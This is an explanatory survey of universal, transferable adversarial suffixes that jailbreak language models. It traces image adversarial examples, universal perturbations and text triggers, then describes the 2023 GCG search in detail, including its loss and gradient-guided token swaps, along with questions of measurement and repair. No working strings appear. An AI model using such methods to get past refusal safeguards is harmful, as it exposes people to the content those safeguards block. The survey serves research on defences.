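# Universal and transferable adversarial suffixes and what they show about the vulnerabilities of language models

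## What universal and transferable suffixes are and what they could show

An adversarial suffix is a short string, found by automated search, that makes a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker writes the request in ordinary words and adds the string at the end. To a human reader, the string is mostly nonsense made up of word fragments, stray punctuation and pieces of instructions. Interest in these strings grew rapidly after Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They found single suffixes that worked on many different requests, and even on commercial chatbots whose inner workings they could not inspect.

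A string like that could show that chatbots share a small number of weaknesses, which developers can find and repair. It could also show that attackers gain a lot from each discovery, because they can use it again and again. Both can be true at once, which makes it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens x₁ … xₙ, the model computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ). The chat software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until a special stop token comes up or the answer reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer of h tokens is therefore a product, in which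 each factor depends on everything before it:

p(xₙ₊₁ … xₙ₊ₕ | x₁ … xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ) × p(xₙ₊₂ | x₁ … xₙ₊₁) × … × p(xₙ₊ₕ | x₁ … xₙ₊ₕ₋₁)

A suffix changes only the text to the right of the bar, which the model conditions on, not the model itself. This can be enough to shift the probability of every token in the answer.

The user's words are only part of that text. Chat software wraps them in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, point out that instruction-following training and safety training are both closely tied to this template. A suffix sits at the end of the user's turn, right before the markers that open the answer.

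Refusal comes late in a model's training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model to predict the next token on huge amounts of internet text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of ideal answers. After that, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning makes answers that the second model scores highly more likely. If these people prefer a polite refusal to instructions for a crime, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

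Making a harmful answer more likely is a weaker effect than eliminating refusals. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 50 plainly worded harmful requests with no attack. With one try per request, the model refused all 50. With 100 tries per request, a fairly strict automated judge found a harmful answer to half of them. The model could therefore already produce these answers with low probability, and an attacker's task is to raise that probability.

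How an attacker can search for a suffix depends on their access to the model. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and read the replies, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. The 2023 search requires white-box access because it uses the model's gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input would alter the output probabilities) to choose which tokens to swap. Anyone has that access to an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, but outsiders don't have it for a commercial chatbot, so it matters whether a string found on one model works on another.

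### Universality, transfer and reach

A suffix is universal if it succeeds on many requests to the same model, including requests that were not used in the search. Testing on those other requests matters because a search can always tailor a string to the requests it uses. Zou and colleagues searched on 25 requests and then tested the result on 100 others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) score universality as the share of a large fixed set of harmful requests on which a suffix succeeds.

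A suffix transfers when it works on a model that the attacker did not use to find it. The model the attacker searched on is the source model, and the one the attacker then tries is the target model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) uses "intra-model transfer" for what others call universality. A suffix can have either property without the other. It may work on every request to its source model but on no other model, or on only a single request but across ten models.

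Reach combines them. It is the share of all request-and-model pairs on which one string succeeds:

reach = successful pairs ÷ (number of requests × number of models)

The term "universal jailbreak" is broader than "universal suffix". It covers any form of attack, such as a role-play script or an encoded message, that works on most requests in a forbidden domain.

Each of these quantities depends on what counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of tested requests on which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or another language model with written instructions. The choice of judge can affect the result more than anything else. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests each, which gave 150 cases per attack. One attack, which translated the requests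 into little-spoken languages, succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers chosen for scoring just translated the request back into English. The success rate of the 2023 suffix search fell less on the same cases, from 66% to 27%.

A model may also give harmful answers without an attack. Vicuna, one of those three models, gave harmful answers to 24% of plain requests and 34% of requests with suffixes, according to the stricter judge, so most of its apparent weakness to suffixes was present without them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) accounts for this by reporting only the gain, which is the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it. For Vicuna, the gain would be ten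 percentage points.

The success rate also depends on the number of tries. If an attack has a 1% chance on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − 0.99ᴷ, or about 60% at 90 tries, even though the attack itself is no better. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing rates from different numbers of tries to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They conclude that two success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it properly. A reach of 75% therefore means little without knowing the requests, the models, the judge and the number of tries.

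### Two readings of a wide reach

If the measurement is sound, and a string of junk really does work against several models and on requests about both fraud and weapons, it can hardly depend on the details of any one model or topic. On one interpretation, the shared-flaw reading, the string must exploit an underlying flaw that the models have in common, meaning a property of a trained model that many different attack strings exploit. If there are few such flaws, a developer who repairs one stops a great many attacks, including strings nobody has found yet. That would be a class-level repair, as opposed to a block on known strings.

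On the reusable-attack reading, the same string matters because it saves the attacker effort. One search, possibly a long and expensive one, produces a suffix that works on many requests and many models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies similarly describes universal jailbreaks as recipes that carry a user through harmful processes requiring many exchanges with a model, which is much more serious than a one-off lapse into rude language. NIST notes that because suffixes transfer, an attacker can use an open-weight model to develop an attack on a closed one.

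Both readings also apply to image classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found one tiny change to the pixels that made an image classifier mislabel most pictures. They concluded both that the classifiers' decision boundaries have a common geometric structure and that an adversary can exploit a single direction to break a classifier on most images.

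Four quantities lie behind all this, and it helps to keep them apart:

- the number of flaws
- the number of working strings per flaw
- the reach of each string
- the cost of repairing a flaw

The reusable-attack reading mostly concerns how widely a suffix works across prompts and models. The shared-flaw reading concerns how many flaws there are, and its hopeful version also concerns how hard they are to fix. Zou and colleagues observed how widely suffixes work, but not the number of flaws or the difficulty of fixing them.

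### One string, 400 pairs

Take 4 models and 100 requests, which makes 400 pairs, and suppose that one string succeeds on 300 of them. Its reach is 75%. (Even this hides something. The string might succeed on all 100 requests to three models and fail completely on the fourth, or on 75 requests to each of the four. The first pattern would suggest that one developer has done something right.)

This could happen in either of two hypothetical worlds. In the one-flaw world, all four models share a single flaw, and 10,000 different strings exploit it. In the fifty-flaw world, the models share 50 flaws, and 200 different strings exploit each one, again making 10,000 in total. For simplicity, each string in either world succeeds on 300 pairs and depends on only one flaw, and all four developers carry out any repair.

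| | One-flaw world | Fifty-flaw world |
|---|---|---|
| Working strings at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After developers block the known string | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| After developers repair one flaw | 0 | 9,800 |
| Repairs needed to end the problem | 1 | 50 |

The observation is equally probable in both worlds, so it doesn't change the odds between them. Someone who thought the one-flaw world was twice as likely as the other before seeing the string should still think so afterwards.

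Blocking the string is nearly useless in either case. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their results before publication. They wrote that the published examples would probably stop working, but that it remained unclear how anyone could fix the underlying problem, if at all. If a famous string no longer works on a chatbot, that is therefore very weak evidence that the underlying problem has been fixed.

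Repairing one flaw stops every string in the one-flaw world but only 2% of them in the fifty-flaw world, where the attacker can switch to another string with exactly the same reach. This remains true through the 49th repair, so a developer who tracked only the strongest available attack would see no progress until the last flaw was fixed.

Strings with narrow reach don't prove that there are many flaws, either. Suppose the one-flaw world has 10,000 strings, each of which succeeds on only 4 pairs because it has to fit its request and its model closely. One repair would still stop them all.

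The table also leaves out how hard each flaw is to repair. Fifty flaws that each take an afternoon to repair may be less trouble than one that nobody knows how to repair without making the model worse. NIST describes a flaw that may be of the second kind. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so hostile text in a document can pass for a command. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. The standard fix for databases is to pass the command and the user's data separately, but a language model takes in both as one sequence of tokens, so the flaw remains hard to repair even though its cause is known. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one does limited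 damage.

### What a search for wide reach can find

Real strings vary in how many requests and models they work on, unlike those in the 400-pair example, and researchers rarely draw them at random. A search that rewards success on many requests and several models will find strings that work widely if any exist, however unusual they are.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 99% of working strings succeed on 4 of the 400 pairs and the other 1% succeed on 300. The average string then succeeds on about 7 pairs, a reach of less than 2%. But a researcher who draws 500 strings at random and keeps the best one will get a 300-pair string more than 99% of the time, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.993. The published string would then have a reach of 75%, while the typical string has a reach of 1%. A search that aims for reach from the start favors broad strings even more. Likewise,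 if most flaws are narrow and a few are broad, the search will keep finding strings that exploit the broad ones.

Searches that did not reward universality give some idea of how much suffixes vary in it. Ben-Tov and colleagues produced 1,200 suffixes on a small version of Google's Gemma 2, each aimed at a single request, and then tried them all on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on somewhere between 20% and 60%. Ball and colleagues ran an ordinary search on a small Llama 3.2 model, using 20 requests that the model refused without a suffix. Of 2,000 combinations of suffix and request, 29 succeeded, or about 1.5%. These results suggest that the suffixes that made the subject famous are far from typical, though they count strings and don't directly measure how many flaws there are.

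Much of the apparent disagreement in the field shrinks once the existence of transferable strings is separated from how reliably a method finds them. Zou and colleagues write that "universal attacks clearly exist in these models", a claim that one good string is enough to establish. Meade and colleagues tested 13 open models and found that most searches failed to yield a string that worked consistently across them. They explicitly do not deny that transferable strings exist, only that the method finds them reliably, so both groups can be right. Existence matters most to an attacker who needs only one string and can search repeatedly, but a developer who wants to know how many flaws there are to repair can learn very little from an exceptional find.

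### Evidence that would separate the readings

If thousands of different strings exploit the same flaw, they should have similar effects on the model's internal activity. Researchers can test this using the refusal direction, which is the model's average internal activity on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activity makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. Ball and colleagues found in all four models they studied that suffixes that pushed the activity further away from this direction succeeded more often on new requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that more universal suffixes had a more dominant influence on the activity at the last few template tokens before the answer, while the request itself had less.

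These results are what one would expect if the strings exploited the same flaw, but they are not conclusive. Every successful attack ends with a model that does not refuse, so the attacks would look somewhat alike near the end of the process even if they exploited different flaws.

If suffixes transfer because models have the same flaws, they should transfer best between models that process text in similar ways. Angell and colleagues tested many kinds of jailbreak, including suffixes, on all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models. They measured the similarity of two models by how far they agreed on which harmless prompts were close to one another. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. This makes it hard to regard transfer as a coincidence. But similar models can share many flaws as easily as one, so the pattern is better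 evidence that models share flaws than that the shared flaws are few.

The most direct evidence on the number of flaws comes from repairing one and seeing which suffixes still work. A class-level repair should stop suffixes that the developer has never seen. For example, the defence in *AnchorRep* (2026) cut the success rate of suffixes on requests other than the ones they were found for from 51.3% to 1.8% on Mistral-7B, an open model. The reduction was about equal for all categories of request. Such a large and even fall is hard to explain if the suffixes exploit many unrelated flaws, at least for suffixes found by this type of search.

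A repair must also survive an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs around it. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger ones. If models had fifty flaws and a repair fixed one, the repaired models would pass a test using old strings that exploited that flaw, but a new search would soon find a string that exploited one of the other 49.

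A failed repair is harder to interpret than a successful one. When Ben-Tov and colleagues suppressed the mechanism they had identified, attack success fell by at least half, though not to zero, with little harm to the model's usefulness. The remaining attacks could succeed because of a second flaw or because the repair of the first was incomplete, and the success rate alone is not enough to tell which. Researchers would have to check whether the suffixes that still work have the same effect inside the model as the ones that stopped working.

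## 2013–2019: Shared weaknesses in image classifiers and early language models

Evidence that separately trained models share weaknesses is ten years older than the 2023 suffixes, and it came from image classifiers. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the brightness of every pixel in a picture and returns a label such as "dog". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier return a wrong label of their choice. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that would

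minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

where f is the classifier and ‖r‖ is the size of the change. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network. The altered pictures, which they called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise did far less damage. Noise that made handwritten digits barely readable still left a classifier right about 51% of them, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong brought its accuracy to zero.

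Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples exploit weaknesses particular to one network. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples built for a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5% to 8% in networks trained on the other, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of the same strength. When they increased the strength of the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white, the error rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise still caused less than 3%. Between two networks of different sizes trained on the same half, the stronger changes caused error rates of 96% and 98%. The weakness therefore did not depend on training on the same images, although sharing them made transfer much stronger.

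### The linear account

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are rare but scattered densely among ordinary points, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. This would explain why ordinary tests miss them, but not why two networks have them in the same places. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler cause.

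The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each pixel value by a learned weight, adds up the results and decides by the total. If the picture is x, the weights are w and the attacker adds a change η, the new total is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the total as far as possible, they change every pixel by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. To lower the total, they do the reverse. With n pixels and an average weight size of m, the total moves by

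ε × m × n

In a picture of 10,000 pixels with an average weight size of 0.05, well-aimed changes of 0.01 per pixel, or 1% of the range from black to white, move the total by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. If the classifier answers "cat" for any total above zero, these changes can lower a picture's score from 3 to −2, so the classifier no longer answers "cat". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, random changes typically move the total by about 0.01 × 0.05 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundred times less. The size of the effect depends on the number of pixels. In a picture of 100 pixels, even the best-aimed changes would move the total by only 0.05.

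Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. The attacker can therefore use the gradient of the network's error in place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step,

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the network's error on the picture x. On one digit classifier, 89.4% of the resulting pictures got a wrong label.

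This account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. A change to an input only has to be close enough to a harmful direction, rather than reach a precise point. Networks that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a change that fools one usually fools the others. When Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples for one network in a committee of twelve, the committee got 87.9% of them wrong. On adversarial examples that both a deep network and a simple linear classifier got wrong, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network's agreement with a less linear type of network, which is confident only near particular points, was only 54.3%.

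*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the linear account of adversarial examples. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions within which the output is exactly linear. If the linear account were exactly true, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them was more nonlinear than a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity, but it is weaker evidence against the looser claim that the effects of many small changes add up, since they can still do so when the network's response changes slope repeatedly along the path.

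### One change for most pictures

If direction matters more than location, a single direction might work on many pictures. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are the image counterpart of universal suffixes. To build one, they go through a set of pictures one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails on a picture, they add the smallest change that pushes that picture across the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier's label changes), then shrink the total to fit a size limit.

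The researchers tested each perturbation on 50,000 pictures that the search had not used and counted how often the label changed. No pixel changed by more than 10 on a scale of roughly 250. The last column averages each perturbation's rates across the six networks to show how widely it works. These rates are measured over pictures, while those for suffixes are measured over requests.

| Source network | Labels changed on the source | Range on the other five | Reach over all six |
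|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% | 58% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% | 57% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% | 53% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% | 49% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% | 65% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% | 64% |

The perturbations that transferred most widely came from the two networks on which the search did worst, so a perturbation's success on its source model is a poor guide to how widely it transfers. The highest transfer rates, 72% to 74%, were between networks of similar design.

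To find out why one perturbation could work on so many pictures, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial change for each of many pictures. Each change is a vector perpendicular to the nearest part of the decision boundary, so it gives the boundary's orientation there. They stacked these vectors in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the vectors lie along each of a set of independent directions. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the singular values would fall off slowly, while for a linear classifier with two labels, only one would be nonzero because all the vectors lie along one line.

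In the real network, the values fell off quickly, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the arrows. To check this, the researchers picked a random perturbation from the space spanned by the top 100 directions. It changed the labels of about 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of the same size from the whole space and 85% for the perturbation found by the full search.

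They also generated five perturbations for one network by shuffling the order of the pictures. The five looked similar but were almost at right angles to one another. Many different attacks can therefore use one common structure, as in the hypothetical one-flaw world. But that structure spans a hundred directions rather than one, and the singular values don't show whether a developer could repair them all together.

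### Counting shared directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried to measure how large the region of adversarial examples around a picture is, and how much of it two models share. They searched for as many directions as possible that were at right angles to one another and along which changing the picture would fool the network. For two simple networks trained on MNIST, they found about 44 such directions per picture on the source model, about 25 of which also fooled the target model. For two convolutional networks, the type then standard for images, the numbers were 15 and 2.

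It would be easy to read this as 25 shared flaws. The mathematics of the method says otherwise. Let α be the share of an attack's strength that would be enough if the attacker aimed it perfectly along the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the largest number of orthogonal directions that all work, to a first approximation, is

k = ⌊1/α²⌋

up to the number of dimensions of the input. If a perfectly aimed attack has five times the strength it needs, α is 1/5 and k is 25. The reason is that a badly aimed push still has some component along the gradient, and a strong enough push can afford to waste the rest. A classifier with a single weight vector would also have 25 such directions. The count measures how much strength the attacker has to spare, so it fits one flaw as well as it fits several.

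Their distance measurements are more informative about shared weaknesses. The decision boundaries of two models were usually closer to each other than either was to a typical picture, even when the models were of quite different kinds. This held whether the distances were measured in an adversarial direction, in a random direction or towards a picture from another class. An attack that goes a little way past the first model's boundary will therefore usually cross the second's too, which fits with the sharp rise in transfer when Szegedy and colleagues made larger changes to their pictures.

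Tramèr and colleagues then asked whether transfer is inevitable between accurate models that are each easy to fool, and built a case where it is not. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model (which can also use products of pixel values) to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. Then they altered two center pixels in every picture. In the 3s one pixel was positive and the other negative, and in the 7s both had the same sign. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic model could use it. A small change could still fool each model, but the change that fooled one did not fool the other, so an attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both. The dataset is artificial, but the result proves that vulnerable models need not share their vulnerabilities, and it suggests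 that transfer depends on what the models have learned to rely on.

### Features and bugs

That idea became the center of the debate with Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

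E[y·f(x)] > 0

where E stands for the average over pictures. It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change δ from a permitted set:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful pattern, meaning one that helps a classifier predict the label, may be robust, like the shape of an ear, or non-robust, like a faint regularity in the pixels that a tiny change can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier will use both kinds. On this view, an adversarial example reverses patterns that do predict the label, and attacks transfer because different networks learn the same patterns from similar data.

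In their main experiment, they slightly altered a picture of, say, a dog until a trained classifier called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, choosing each new label at random. To a person, almost every picture now had the wrong label. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained normally. The new classifier can only have learned to do this from something in the tiny alterations.

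Goh (2019) objected in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations might also carry faint traces of robust features. In Goh's analysis, these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment deals with this objection. Ilyas and colleagues gave every picture of one class the same wrong label, for example by labeling all dogs as cats. A classifier that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and do badly on the test, but the new classifier still got 43.7% right.

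*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that this explanation is incomplete. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained from different random starting points. These changes fooled the source network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Changes made with the standard method fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively. Nakkiran then repeated the stricter relabelling experiment. A classifier trained on the standard adversarial examples got 23.7% of ordinary pictures right, but one trained on the non-transferring examples got only 2.5%. The second classifier had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, because the alterations contained nothing useful to learn.

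A second demonstration used pictures that were either all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and some wrong labels. The right rule is obvious and would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorized nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. This weakness came from overfitting. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so stopping training earlier would have prevented it.

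In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Ilyas's group replied that they had never denied that bugs could cause adversarial examples. They argued that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since the examples without useful features were the ones that did not transfer. That seems right, and the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Later work has kept the distinction between bugs and features but questioned how "real" the features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures, and described them as shortcuts specific to one way of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) again separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

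Nakkiran's result matters most for the question of how many flaws there are. Attacks that transfer exploit what several models have in common, and they are a selected subset of all attacks, much like the published suffixes. Other weaknesses can be specific to one model, and they are not rare, since Nakkiran's search found one for nearly every picture. A developer could therefore fix every weakness that lets attacks transfer and still have a model that an attacker with white-box access can fool at will.

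### Universal triggers for text

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) extended universal attacks to language models in several tasks. An attacker cannot change a word by 1%, as they can a pixel, so the search used gradients averaged over a batch of inputs to estimate which token swaps would strengthen the attack. The resulting triggers are short strings that the attacker can add to any input. In most of these experiments, the triggers went at the front.

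Adding three words to positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The effect was larger in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues searched for words to add using two models, then tested them on a third that represented words differently. Adding one common negative word to the second sentence cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first.

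Here Wallace and colleagues could identify the cause. In the training data, certain words occurred far more often in contradictory sentences than in others, and the trigger word ranked first by this measure. Models had learned to answer "contradiction" when they saw such words. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the gradient search and took the words most strongly tied to that label. Three of these words each cut one model's accuracy to below 4%. The many attacks exploited one flaw, which was in the data that all three models had learned from. Triggers worked less well on contradictory sentences, where they lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspected that models recognize that one sentence follows from another mainly by the words the two share, which a fixed trigger can't supply.

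Transfer rates varied much more for models that answer questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. The trigger contained a false answer, and an attack counted as a success only if the model picked exactly that phrase. A trigger for "why" questions succeeded 31.6% of the time on its source model and 49.7% on a target model, while a trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% on the same source model but 4.2% on the same target. Searching on two copies of the source model at once improved seven of the nine transfer rates for "who", "when" and "where" questions, but usually reduced success on the source. Deleting any word from a trigger weakened it on the source model, but some deletions strengthened it on the target and raised the "why" trigger's success there to 72.9%. The researchers chose the deletions by querying the target, so part of this gain comes from fitting the trigger to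 it. Apparently, a single trigger can contain some words that exploit a weakness the models share and others that only fit one model.

The experiment closest to the later suffixes used GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues searched for a six-token trigger that would make its smallest version, with 117 million parameters, produce racist text whatever the user wrote. The trigger they found was nonsense to a reader, but 63 of 100 samples generated with it contained an explicitly racist statement. On a version three times as large, the rate was 58%. GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse requests, so the trigger did not have to overcome a safeguard. Wallace and colleagues noted that the models they attacked were trained on the same dataset, and they left the search for triggers that transfer between seemingly unrelated models to future work.

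### What this meant for repair

By 2019 researchers had found several shared causes, and the natural repair was adversarial training, in which the developer builds attacks during training and teaches the network to answer them correctly. The developer looks for the network that minimizes

E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y)]

where L is the network's error and Δ is the set of changes that the developer wants it to withstand. Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple form of this, and the error of their digit classifier on new adversarial examples of the same kind fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that stronger attacks during training and larger networks both reduced transfer. Much later, *PubDef* (2023) tested a defended classifier against 264 combinations of source model and attack method, and concluded that training on a few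 of them was enough to capture the directions that transferring attacks use. That is close to a class-level repair, at least for transferring attacks on images.

Some early gains in robustness were weaker than they appeared. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far adversarial training had moved a network's decision boundary. The gap between the boundaries of an undefended and a defended network was 0.63, compared with 0.32 between two undefended networks. Both gaps were small relative to the attacks, which had a strength of 5. Adversarial training mainly made the network's gradients less useful, which hindered attackers who searched for attacks using that network but not those who used another model.

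The formula also shows why coverage was narrow, since it gives no guarantee about changes outside Δ. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to reject pictures of pure random noise, and its error on them fell to zero, but one gradient step on a noise picture fooled it again. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on ten universal perturbations and then ran an adaptive attack by searching for a new one. The new perturbation changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%. After a second round of retraining the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement. Ilyas's group agreed with critics that small pixel changes are a very small subset of what a classifier should withstand.

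Making a classifier more robust can also reduce its ordinary accuracy if the repair stops it from using non-robust features that help it. Ilyas and colleagues showed in a mathematical model that robustness can conflict with accuracy for this reason, although they also described similar cases in which one classifier achieves both. In experiments, retraining VGG-F slightly increased its ordinary errors, whereas adversarial training on handwritten digits reduced them, from 0.94% to 0.78% with a larger network. The loss in accuracy probably depends on how much of the accuracy on a given task comes from non-robust features.

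Wallace and colleagues left defences for text to future work. Their results on natural language inference suggest that training on data without words that give away the label would remove the cause of the weakness in that task. They did not identify a similar cause for the nonsense string that worked on GPT-2.

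## 2023: One suffix for many requests and several chatbots

By 2023 companies were offering chatbots that, unlike GPT-2, were trained to refuse harmful requests, and researchers did not know whether a nonsense string could defeat that training. In June, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that existing automated searches mostly failed against these models. A month later, after changing surprisingly little about the search, Zou and colleagues had suffixes that worked on nearly every request to some open models and on many requests to ChatGPT.

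### Why earlier searches had failed

Carlini and colleagues tested whether two existing white-box searches could find up to 30 tokens that would make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. When the tokens came after the user's question, the stronger search succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a version of Meta's LLaMA that had learned to chat but had no safety training, and only 8% on Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training. The low rate on Vicuna made safety training appear effective.

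The chat template was part of the difficulty. Earlier attackers had usually controlled the last tokens before the model's output, but a chat template inserts markers between the user's text and the answer, so the attacker has to influence the answer with tokens further from it.

A low success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the search is weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the two searches on problems known to have solutions. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of each Wikipedia passage and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. When a sequence led to a very rare output, they knew that at least one input could produce it. They then ran both searches to look for any input that did. The stronger search solved 11.1% of these problems, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The weaker one solved 3.1% and 9.5%. Since every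 problem had a solution, every failure was due to the search. The test used only GPT-2, but if these searches fail on most solvable problems with an easy model, their failure on a harder one is little evidence that it is safe.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked four chat systems that accept images, and there they could make the model produce toxic text every time. With pixels, unlike tokens, an attacker can follow the gradient smoothly. They conjectured that a better text search would succeed too. (Two of them, Carlini and Nasr, were also among the authors of the paper that proved them right.)

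### What the search minimizes

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. Searching for a full harmful answer would be harder, because a request has many possible harmful answers and the attacker does not know which one the model is most likely to give. Each token a model generates depends on the ones before it, so a model that has agreed to help will usually go on to do so. The phrase restates the request because a suffix could otherwise make the model agree by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

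If r is the request, s the suffix and t the affirmative opening, the quantity to minimize is

L(s) = −log p(t | r, s)

This is called the loss. It is zero if the model is certain to start with t, and it grows as that opening becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of about 14%, a loss of 1.0 to 37% and a loss of 0.5 to 61%. The search only makes the opening likely. The formula doesn't measure whether a harmful answer follows, so the researchers have to check that afterwards.

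With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, even a ten-token suffix has about 300,000 possible single-token swaps, and finding the exact loss for each would mean running the model about 300,000 times. The gradient can instead estimate how much each swap would raise or lower the loss, for all of them at once. A list of 30,000 numbers represents each position in the suffix, with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other token, and the gradient is taken with respect to these numbers.

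These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing one token with another is a large change. The method therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them to get their true losses. It keeps the best swap and repeats the process from the new suffix. Zou and colleagues named this Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG.

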